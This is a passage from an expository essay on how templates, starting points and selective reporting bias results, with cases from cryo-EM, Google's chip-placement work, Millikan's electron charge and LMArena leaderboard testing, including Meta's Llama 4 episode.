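| Noise vector | Overlap | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.5) |
| (−0.7, 0.9) | −0.7 | (0.7, −0.9) |
| (0.3, −1.1) | 0.3 | (0.3, −1.1) |
| (−0.8, −0.3) | −0.8 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Average: (0, 0) | | Average: (0.75, −0.30) |

Flipping makes every first entry positive, so the first entries add up. The second entries still have mixed signs, and with more vectors they would cancel.

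The general case works the same way. Any noise vector can be written as n = ax + e, where a is its overlap with the template x and e is the part perpendicular to the template. Flipping turns this into |a|x plus or minus e. Since a is a standard normal number, |a| averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The sign of a is independent of e, so the e terms cancel and the average of the flipped vectors tends to 0.80x. Without flipping, the positive and negative values of a also cancel, and the average tends to zero.

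The leftover noise in the average has length about √(d/M). If the template is a picture with 10,000 pixels, averaging 100 flipped vectors gives a correlation with the template of only 0.08. With 10,000 vectors the correlation is 0.62, and with a million it is 0.99. Collecting more data is the usual way to reduce noise, but here it makes the false picture sharper.

The template determined only whether each vector was flipped. Those decisions can still matter because there is one for every vector and they all favour the same picture.

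If each vector did contain the template, with a random sign and a tenth of the strength of the noise, the average would tend to 0.802 times the template instead of 0.798. The template is almost equally likely to come out with or without a real signal, so seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

### Einstein from noise

Structural biologists face this problem in cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), a method for working out the shape of a molecule from electron images of many frozen copies. Electrons damage the molecules, so the dose has to be low and each image is mostly noise. Researchers average many images to bring out the signal, but they first have to line the images up, often by comparing each one with a reference picture.

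The standard demonstration of what can go wrong uses a photograph of Einstein as the reference and pure noise as the images. A program shifts each noise image to the position where it best matches the photograph, then averages the shifted images. A figure in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with Helen Saibil, shows Einstein's face emerging from 1,000 images of white noise.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out what the average converges to. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine where edges and outlines appear. For white Gaussian noise, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of noise images averaged. The magnitudes converge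 to positive values that generally differ from the template's, so the result is a recognisable Einstein but not an exact copy.

Image size matters because it determines how many positions the program can choose from. Flipping a sign offers two options, and the better one has an average overlap of 0.80. An image with d pixels offers d shifts if it wraps around at the edges, and for large d the best overlap grows roughly as √(2 log d), which is 4.3 for 10,000 pixels. If the template's waves are also of fairly even strength, the magnitudes become proportional to the template's as d grows, and the average approaches a scaled copy of it. The squared phase error of a wave is then about

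1 / (4M |X|² log d)

where |X| is the magnitude of that wave in the template. Strong waves therefore settle first. For a template of length one with 10,000 equally strong waves, |X|² is 1/10,000. The formula gives a typical phase error of about 30 degrees with 1,000 noise images, 9 degrees with 10,000 and 3 degrees with 100,000.

Real noise isn't always white or Gaussian. In simulations with uniform or Poisson noise, Balanov and colleagues found that the phase error stopped falling when signals were only eight numbers long, but fell at the expected rate when they were 1,024 numbers long. They also proved that the average stays positively correlated with the template for a very wide range of noise, so the bias remains even where the phases don't converge.

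#### Rotations

Molecules in a microscope also lie at different angles, which sliding images doesn't account for. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a simplified version in which each observation is a cloud of numbered points. A program rotates or mirrors each cloud to fit a template shape, then averages the clouds.

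When the clouds contain only noise, the average keeps the template's principal directions but may be stretched or squashed along them. If the template is equally wide in every direction, the average tends to an exact scaled copy of it. In one dimension, the only possible rotation is a change of sign, and Yin and Ling's formula gives the same 0.80 as before. In two dimensions it gives about 1.15, because the program has more rotations to choose from when matching the noise to the template.

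They demonstrated this with a three-dimensional Mickey Mouse head made of 4,000 points. The head became visible after they averaged about 10,000 clouds of noise, even when they removed one dimension from each cloud to imitate the flat images a microscope takes. The number of clouds needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in the template.

More observations reduce the random scatter around the biased average but don't remove the bias, which also persists when there is a weak signal. If the template has at least as many dimensions as each observation, a weak signal changes the expected average only in proportion to the square of its strength. Likewise, in the sign-flip example, doubling the signal from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the amount it adds to the result, from 0.004 to 0.016.

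Yin and Ling assume a known correspondence between the points in a cloud and those in the template, and they allow mirror images, which aren't possible orientations of a real molecule. Their result therefore applies to alignment and doesn't give the size of the bias in a complete cryo-EM analysis.

### Selecting data that resemble the template

Researchers can also use a template before alignment, to find the molecules. A micrograph, the large image from the microscope, shows many copies of a molecule at unknown positions. Cryo-EM researchers call these copies particles. Picking software scans the micrograph and cuts out patches that look like particles. In template matching, it keeps a patch when the patch's overlap with a template exceeds a threshold T.

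In the sign-flip example, this is equivalent to discarding vectors instead of flipping them. The results below are for one template and white noise.

| Threshold T | Share of noise vectors kept | Average of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 times the template |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 times the template |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 4.04 times the template |

If the data are all noise, the few patches that pass a strict threshold resemble the template more than those that pass a looser one. When real particles are present, a higher threshold also removes false picks, so no single setting is safe in every case.

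Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, tested this on standard software. They made 1,000 micrographs of pure noise and searched them with a threshold of 3.8, using 20 views of a known molecule as templates. The search picked 200,000 "particles". They then used the program RELION, without giving it the templates, to sort these into 20 groups and average each group. The averages closely resembled views of the molecule.

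The table shows why the averages were so clean. Each patch had 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels. If the groups were equal in size, each contained 10,000 patches, and the leftover noise would have had a length of about √(2,304/10,000) = 0.48, compared with 4.04 for the template.

In another experiment, Balanov and colleagues put real particles of an enzyme, beta-galactosidase, into noisy micrographs and picked them using views of a completely different structure, a ribosome from the malaria parasite. The final three-dimensional map was a hybrid of the two. Its correlation with the true structure was 0.59, compared with 0.69 for the correct template. A researcher who didn't know the answer might not notice such a small drop. They point out that a wrong template similar to the true structure could be even harder to detect.

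Replacing the template with a neural network doesn't necessarily help, because the network's training examples can have the same effect. In one test, researchers trained one copy of the picker Topaz on beta-galactosidase and another on the ribosome, then gave both micrographs of beta-galactosidase. The ribosome-trained copy's picks produced averages with clear ribosome-like features, and the resulting map had a correlation of 0.08 with the true structure, compared with 0.24 for the other copy. Even the correct training gave a poor map under these conditions, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how well Topaz works on good data.

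#### Where the averaging starts

Many programs start from a template and replace it with an improved average at each step. This weakens the influence of the first guess without removing it. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov and colleagues sorted 500,000 images of pure noise into groups, starting from 30 views of beta-galactosidase. After 20 rounds, the averages still visibly resembled those views, although less than when the researchers had used the views to pick the patches.

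Repeating the alignment from an unrelated starting reference can help show whether the template or the starting point produced the expected result. A test in *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* used a single view of an HIV protein as the template to pick "particles" from pure noise, then aligned them from three different starting references: a random noise image, a blurred circle and the average of the picked particles. If the protein appears whatever the starting reference, it came from the picking, but if it appears only with a reference that resembles it, the starting point is the more likely cause.

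### The dispute over an HIV protein

Researchers argued publicly in 2013 about the HIV protein in that test. Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and their co-workers had published two structures of the spike that HIV uses to enter cells. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) described a hollow, cage-like shape at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The second paper, in *PNAS* in 2013, claimed a resolution of 6 ångströms, fine enough to show some of the protein's internal structure.

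Critics Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam responded in the same journal, mainly questioning whether the images contained the protein at all. Henderson's *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* (2013) used the Einstein example to describe an experimenter who "honestly believes" the images contain a signal. He explained how picking with a template can produce a convincing three-dimensional map from noise.

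In *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, van Heel (2013) demonstrated the effect with micrographs of random noise. He also objected that both papers repeatedly emphasised their "reference-free" and "gold standard" methods, but neither stated how the researchers selected the particles.

Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski published a reply defending the validity of both structures. The methods their papers emphasised offer some protection, since a reference-free analysis can't copy a template during alignment and the "gold standard" keeps two halves of the data separate. But the later experiments in *Structure from Noise* also used reference-free methods after picking, and the template still appeared in the results. Such methods can't resolve van Heel's objection, because the selection happens before they are applied.

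The critics showed that noise can produce such a map, but they didn't show that it did in this case. Still, the map's agreement with what biologists expected is poor evidence that the map is correct, since a template could have produced that agreement from empty images. Better evidence would come from the original micrographs and a full record of how the researchers picked the particles, which would let others repeat the selection with a different template or none.

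### Processing two halves separately

Cryo-EM researchers commonly check a map by splitting the images in half and building a map from each half independently. They then compare the two maps at each level of detail using the Fourier shell correlation, which is 1 where the maps agree perfectly and about 0 where they have nothing in common. They report the resolution as the level of detail at which the correlation falls below a conventional threshold.

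Random noise in one half of the images shouldn't match random noise in the other. Comparing the halves therefore catches a common problem, in which a program lines up the images using noise in its own current map and strengthens that noise with every round. If the halves stay separate, each develops its own false detail, and the two disagree.

The check can fail if both halves used the same outside guess. In the sign-flip example with 10,000 pixels, take two halves of a million noise vectors each, with no vectors in common. Their averages still have a correlation of about 0.98 because both halves used the same template.

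Balanov and colleagues tried this with pure-noise micrographs in *Structure from Noise*. They picked 100,000 patches from each half and built two maps without a reference. The maps agreed well when the team picked patches by template matching or with Topaz as its developers trained it, but agreement was close to zero when the team picked patches at random. They set Topaz to accept patches it gave a 25% chance of being a particle, instead of the usual 50%. The lower threshold makes it easier to pick noise, but they say researchers with difficult data often lower it too.

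The random picks show that the agreement came from the selection, not the mapping software. A laboratory could make the same comparison by running noise through its entire procedure, including the picking. Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, suggest making several independent reconstructions and varying how the images are prepared. This helps only if the variations include the step that introduced the guess.

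### Replacing fine detail with noise

*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) describes a second check, which measures false detail directly. At fine scales the images contain far more noise than signal, so repeated alignment can reinforce the noise and make a map look sharper than it is. The researcher replaces everything in the images finer than a chosen scale with random noise of the same strength, then repeats the whole alignment. If the two half-maps still agree on any detail finer than that scale, that detail must be false, because the images no longer contain any real detail that fine.

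Let F be the agreement between the half-maps at some fine scale with the original images, and N the agreement after substitution. The corrected figure is

(F − N) / (1 − N)

If F is 0.6 and N is 0.2, the corrected agreement is 0.5. If N is also 0.6, the corrected agreement is 0, and the apparent detail is worthless.

Chen and colleagues wrote that researchers had been reluctant to use the two main safeguards because these gave lower estimates of resolution. This reluctance is also a way to steer the result, since a laboratory that prefers whichever check gives the higher resolution estimate will tend to keep its false detail.

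Noise substitution can't test anything coarser than the chosen scale, so a map whose overall shape came from a template could pass. The test can also fail if the substitution is made after picking. Suppose a researcher uses a detailed template to pick patches from pure noise, then replaces their fine detail. The software selected the original patches because their fine detail matched the template, so F is high. The substitution removes that detail, so N falls to about zero and the formula treats all of the false detail as genuine. Making the substitution in the micrographs before picking would avoid this, because the software would then select new noise that matched the template, and N would be high as well.

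#### Leaving something out of the template

Researchers can also make the template less informative. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov and colleagues recommend smooth templates without fine detail. When a picker uses a smooth template on noise, the result tends toward that template, so any finer detail in the final map must have come from another source. That detail could still be noise that the alignment reinforced, which the substitution test measures.

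A related method is to remove part of the molecule from the template and see whether that part appears in the map. Bronwyn Lucas, Benjamin Himes and Nikolaus Grigorieff (2023) call this baited reconstruction. By the sign-flip calculation, noise cancels in every direction outside the template, so if the missing part appears, that is evidence of a real signal. The test is less reliable when the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. *Structure from Noise* proves that the false picture is then a distorted version of the template. The distortion could spread into the edge of the gap, so removing a part well away from the rest of the template would be a better test.

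### Google's chip layouts

A starting point can also contain useful information when the data are real and everyone agrees that the output works. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. A chip contains large blocks, such as memories, and a great many small logic cells. Their reinforcement learning program placed the large blocks one at a time and earned a higher reward for layouts with short, uncrowded wiring. They reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat human engineers' layouts.

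A chip has too many small cells to place individually, so the software first groups them. In Circuit Training, the code that Google later released, this step used each cell's position in a rough layout that a commercial design tool had already made. Critics argued that the program therefore benefited from another program's solution to much the same problem.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They replaced the tool's positions with useless ones that put every cell at the same point, then ran the system again. The wires in the finished layout of their test chip were roughly 7 to 10% longer. They also found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did better than Circuit Training.

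Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the learning program itself never receives the positions, which only help to balance the groups of cells. They found no loss of quality when they left the positions out and adjusted the grouping. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the program on other chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early.

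*Nature* added a warning to the article in 2023 while its editors investigated. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the developers stressed the importance of training on other chips first and reported that Google had used the method for later generations of its AI chips. Google also released a pre-trained version. Google's continued use of the method is good evidence that it is useful to the company, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting positions.

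The two ablations had different results partly because they changed different things. Putting every cell at one point removes the information, but the grouping software still runs on positions that make no sense, which could make the program look more dependent on the positions than it is. Goldie and colleagues changed the grouping to suit the missing positions, which is a fairer test of whether the method needs them but doesn't show how much they helped in runs that used them. Settling this would require running the method with and without the positions, and with and without the earlier training, on chips that outsiders can examine, since Google's own chip designs are confidential.

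It is also still disputed whether the method beats the best conventional tools when both get the same information and computing time. Even by the critics' figures, most of the layout's quality didn't depend on the starting positions, whereas Einstein's face disappears completely without the photograph. But a 7 to 10% difference could decide which method wins if the competing layouts are within a few percent of each other.

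## Choosing among runs and settings without deceiving oneself

In the dispute over Google's chip layouts, a difference of a few percent could have decided which method won. A researcher can often gain that much by running a program many times and reporting the best run, without changing the data, the objective or the starting point. Every run is genuine, and anyone who repeats the reported one with the same settings will get the same number. The researcher steers the result by deciding which runs to keep, when to stop and what to report, and the code usually doesn't record those decisions.

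### How far the best run lies above the average

Scores vary by chance between training runs because a program usually starts from random settings and receives its examples in a random order. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of one point. A single run then has a 0.933 probability of scoring below 71.5, and the probability that ten independent runs all do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.50. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of beating 71.5, although the method is no better. The best run's expected score is slightly higher, at 71.54, because it occasionally scores far above average.

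| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The first ten runs add more to the lead than the next 90, so an afternoon of trying things may be enough to get a misleading number.

Suppose a rival method is one point better, with an average of 71 and the same spread. The worse method wins 24% of the time if each method gets one run, but 68% of the time if it gets ten runs to the rival's one and its designer reports the best. This can easily happen when researchers tune their own method carefully and run the competitor once with its standard settings.

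Giving both methods ten runs and comparing the best of each is fairer, but it favours methods whose scores vary more. If the worse method's scores have a standard deviation of two points, its best run is expected to score 73.1, compared with 72.5 for the better method.

Picking the best is not always a mistake, because the candidates may really differ. Suppose ten versions of a program differ in true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and chance adds variation of the same size to their scores. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the best is expected to lie 2.18 points above the average. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. In general, the real share is

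s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is the standard deviation due to chance. The designer is right to choose the top version but wrong to quote its score as an estimate of how good it is.

Selecting among runs also weakens the evidence that a match provides for a hypothesis. In the earlier example, an unsteered run matched with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis was true and 0.1 if it was false. A researcher who makes 20 independent runs and reports any match will almost certainly get one if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, she will still get one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.14, even though each run is sound on its own.

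### Stopping when the answer looks right

A researcher can also select a result within a single analysis by making corrections until the answer looks right and then stopping. The best-known example concerns the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it using tiny charged drops of oil, and in 1913 he reported 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹. According to the American Physical Society article *August, 1913*, his result was probably low because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air.

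SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the measurements that followed Millikan's. According to Feynman, each was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at a higher number. He wrote that physicists whose results were well above Millikan's looked for something wrong and found a reason to discard them, but "didn't look so hard" when they got a number close to Millikan's.

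This can happen even if every correction is defensible, as with the researcher who stopped correcting her exponent at 1.48. It can also spoil a correct result. If the errors that push a measurement up cancel the errors that push it down, removing only the upward errors makes the result too low.

The published measurements fit Feynman's story less well than its fame suggests. These are some of the values that SciPython, a website about scientific programming, collected, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

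| Year | Measurement | Value | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |
| 1936 | Kellström | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | 1.5998 | 0.0017 |

The measured values rose from Millikan's to slightly above the modern one between 1928 and 1931, rather than gradually over decades. The rise came as physicists turned to X-ray methods, and later values scattered on both sides of the modern one. The oil-drop result of 1936 was even lower than Millikan's, which a pull toward his value can't explain. Wadlund's result fits the story best, since it almost equals Millikan's and is below the modern value by more than four times its stated uncertainty. Bäcklin's 1929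 result is also low, but its margin of error includes the modern value.

Feynman's story is plausible, but SciPython's list of measurements isn't strong evidence for it. Feynman gave no citation, and the list includes only the papers its author could obtain, with no new measurement between 1917 and 1928. Published values also can't show why someone stopped making corrections.

Historians have better evidence about Millikan himself, because his notebooks survive. Between February and April 1912 he took data on many more drops than he reported, although his paper described the drops as "not a selected group". According to APS, David Goodstein of Caltech analysed the notebooks and concluded that Millikan left drops out because the observations were incomplete, not because their charges disappointed him. If Goodstein is right, the selection may not have steered the result, but it would still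 matter whether Millikan judged an observation incomplete before or after he calculated the charge.

When a Caltech experimenter described a result that had needed complicated corrections, Feynman used to ask how they had decided when to stop correcting, and whether they had decided before they could see the effect on the outcome.

Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data makes false alarms more common, and in a simple case statisticians can calculate by how much. Suppose a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. A researcher who applies it to all the data so far after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the result is positive, will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. With ten batches the figure is about 19%.

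### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists call it *circular analysis*, or double dipping, when researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about this in brain research in 2009. The risk is especially high with brain recordings because researchers can choose from so many places and moments.

Suppose a scan measures activity at 10,000 places in the brain, and the measurements are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who keeps only the places that score above 3 will find about 13, with an average score of 3.3. If she tests those places on the same scan, the effect will seem very strong. On a second scan, the same places would average about zero. Cryo-EM researchers make the same kind of error when they pick patches of noise with a strict threshold, although their threshold applies to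 resemblance to a template.

Circular analysis can be less obvious when the researcher divides the data instead of discarding any. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study of how often neurons fire before and after a treatment. The researchers find no overall change, but they notice that some neurons fire more and others less. They then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find an apparent effect.

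Noise can produce it. Suppose every neuron has a true rate of 10, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The half with the lower first measurements will average 8.4, and the other half will average 11.6. Both halves will average 10 the second time, because their true rates never differed. The "quiet" neurons will seem to have gained 1.6 and the "active" ones to have lost 1.6, even if the treatment did nothing. Splitting the neurons by one set of early measurements and calculating the change from a separate early set would remove this effect.

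Researchers can do this without noticing, because exploring and testing often overlap. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* commends the researchers behind an early study for openly saying that they chose the time windows they analysed "after inspection of difference waves", that is, after seeing when the recordings differed. More often, researchers alternate between looking at plots and running tests for months, until they no longer know which came first.

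*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* extends the problem from noise to existing knowledge. If a new theory of the brain implies something neuroscientists already know, confirming that fact may look like support for what is new in the theory. Researchers can easily miss this mistake when they compare the theory with a weak alternative that leaves out the known fact. Collecting fresh data doesn't help, since the known fact will turn up again. The comparison has to include a model that already contains that fact.

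### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies that develop language models can select on a much larger scale, because they often have many versions of a model ready at once. They can compare these versions on sites such as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates strength from paired contests. On the usual scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 means winning about 64%.

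*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many anonymous versions before a release and didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. It identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The study found none from academic laboratories.

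To measure how much this helps, they submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, because a company that submits several copies and publishes the highest-scoring one is exploiting ordinary noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is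 harder to attribute to noise alone, and probably reflects some real difference in what voters liked.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one summary of their simulation, and about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

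The best-of-N table explains most of this. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. A gain of 50 from 20 versions requires 27, and a gain of 11 from 50 requires only 5. LMArena counts only luck in the votes, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in true strength, and those differences don't shrink. LMArena considers gains from these differences legitimate, since they come from a better model and a good test should help developers find their best one.

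This is a reasonable defence if the company releases the version that won and the reader cares about voters' preferences. The score is still a poor guide to how the company's other models compare with those of a company that submitted only one version. Singh and colleagues simulated a case where the weaker of two model families ranked higher because its developer could pick from many private tests.

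Whether the practice was secret is more disputed. LMArena says it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company may submit as many versions as the site can handle. It also says it helped Cohere, where many of the study's authors worked, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But in the same reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, as Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

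Private versions also give a company more of the site's data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, compared with 23.5% when the mixture contained none. LMArena objected that the result is weak evidence about scores from human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment does show that developers can fit a model to a particular test.

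### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and reported that "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The downloadable version was a different model, and about a week after the release it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced that LMArena was changing its own rules.

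A drop from second place to 32nd is probably too large to be explained by luck in the votes, although The Decoder cautions that many models had very similar scores. More likely, Meta tuned one version to please voters and released another to the public. Fresh votes would not have corrected this, because the score fairly measured the experimental version's popularity.

Meta gave a vague answer when The Verge asked about it. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* paraphrases the company as saying that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also notes that the benchmark site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven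 quality people saw on early problems in the software that other companies used to run the models.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, so his word alone might not settle the matter, but it agrees with the evidence LMArena published at the time. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can choose the best version for each test without training any of them on the answers.

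Reporting scores from a different version of a model for each test can be misleading even if each score is accurate. Suppose one version scores 90 on conversation and 70 on mathematics, and another scores 70 and 90. A table that shows only the better score for each test suggests that a single model scores 90 on both, when neither version does.

The episode damaged Meta's reputation among AI researchers and developers (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). The company didn't release another language model until Muse Spark in April 2026.

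### What has changed since

LMArena first planned to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The policy it published in September (LMArena, 2025) covered any model the site had tested anonymously before release, but required "enough" new votes to remove the mark rather than a fixed number.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because they are cast after the company has chosen a version. The correction is gradual if the site pools them with the old votes. A version that gained 20 points from lucky votes would keep about 10 of those points after an equal number of new votes, and about 5 after three times as many.

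Arena also changed its rules in response to the other half of the Llama 4 problem. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a company list a model just before its general release if the company confirms in writing that the public will get an identical model. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. The latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the requirement that the models be identical.

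LMArena still hasn't adopted two of the main recommendations from Singh and colleagues: publishing every score, including those of versions a company drops, and setting a strict public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The current rules still let companies test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing, so a reader can't tell whether a given score is the best of 2 or the best of 27. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

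The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta. It now refers to one provider that tested 27 versions before releasing one model publicly, which ranked second.

Companies also choose the settings in which they test their own models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that they publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, the prompts or the number and kind of attempts. In the published scores of September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat GPT-6 on multi-step coding tasks, but Marie doubts that this is the whole truth. If one company tried 20 combinations of harness and prompt and its competitor tried two, the extra combinations may explain part of the difference between their scores.

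### Fixing the analysis in advance

The most direct remedy is to make the choices before seeing what they do to the answer. In *pre-registration*, researchers deposit a dated plan somewhere they can't alter it, then follow it. For a learning process, the plan should cover at least the following:

1. The claim, and which results would count for and against it.
2. The data, with rules for excluding any of them.
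3. The methods to compare, with the same number of runs and the same amount of tuning for each.
4. When a run stops, and when the whole study stops.
5. The number to report, such as the average and standard deviation of all runs.

After the study, the researchers report every planned run and list any departures from the plan. They include crashed runs, because people tend to be more willing to call a run a crash when its result is disappointing.

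Runs that would mislead if only the best were reported are useful when averaged. For the two methods that score 70 and 71 on average, with a standard deviation of one point, ten runs each are enough that the worse method has the higher average only about 1% of the time.

The main drawback of fixing a plan in advance is that researchers lose flexibility. They have to anticipate problems they haven't met, and a plan written too early may commit them to a bad method. They can still investigate surprises, but they have to label the results as exploratory and test them again on new data. Running every method ten times also takes a lot of compute and may be infeasible for the largest models.

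A plan doesn't protect against choices the researchers made before they wrote it. Someone who has already tried 20 settings can pre-register the best one and present it as her only attempt. A vague plan lets researchers choose among runs and settings later, and a researcher who dislikes the outcome may never publish it. The plan may also itself steer the result. If it includes the term 9(b − 1.5)² from the first example, following it will still give an exponent near 1.5.

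### Hiding the answer until the method is frozen

Sometimes researchers can't plan everything, because they need to inspect the data to find faults in the equipment. Physicists who face this problem may use *blind analysis*. They work with the real data but hide the final answer from themselves, often by adding a secret number to it. They remove this number only after they agree that the analysis is finished.

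The researcher who fitted the exponent in y = x^b could have her software draw a random number between −1 and 1, store it where she can't see it, and add it to every exponent it displays. Suppose the software draws 0.43.

| Step | True exponent (hidden) | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| Remove readings from a faulty sensor | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Cut points outside the law's range | 1.40 | 1.83 |
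| Give noisy readings less weight | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| Remove readings entered twice | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| Correct a timing error | 1.22 | 1.65 |

Without the offset, she stopped at 1.48 because it was close to her prediction of 1.5. Now she sees 1.91 and can't tell whether it is close to her prediction, so she finishes her checks and finds two errors that had pushed the exponent up. Correcting them lowers the displayed value to 1.65. She freezes the method, reveals the offset and calculates 1.65 − 0.43 = 1.22. She has already agreed to publish the result, whatever it is.

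The offset has to be large compared with the difference she cares about. If she knew the offset lay between −0.05 and 0.05, she could still steer toward 1.5 quite accurately. She also has to avoid plots or intermediate results that would let her work out the answer.

Blinding makes faults harder to find, because an absurd answer is a useful sign that something is broken, and the hidden offset may conceal it. Someone also has to build the blinding system and keep the offset secret. If a researcher finds a real mistake after removing the offset, she should correct it but report the result with and without the correction, so that readers can see how much she changed the result after seeing it.

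With a hidden offset added to the result, a researcher can't keep making corrections until the answer looks right. The offset does nothing about choices already in place, such as a template or an added term in the objective. It also doesn't help when the expected result is easy to recognise despite the offset. In cryo-EM, for example, adding a number to the brightness of an image wouldn't hide Einstein's face.

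### Opening held-out data once

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against selection with held-out data. They train on one part of the data and compare versions on another, the validation set. After choosing one final version, they test it once on a third, held-out part and report that score, whatever it is.

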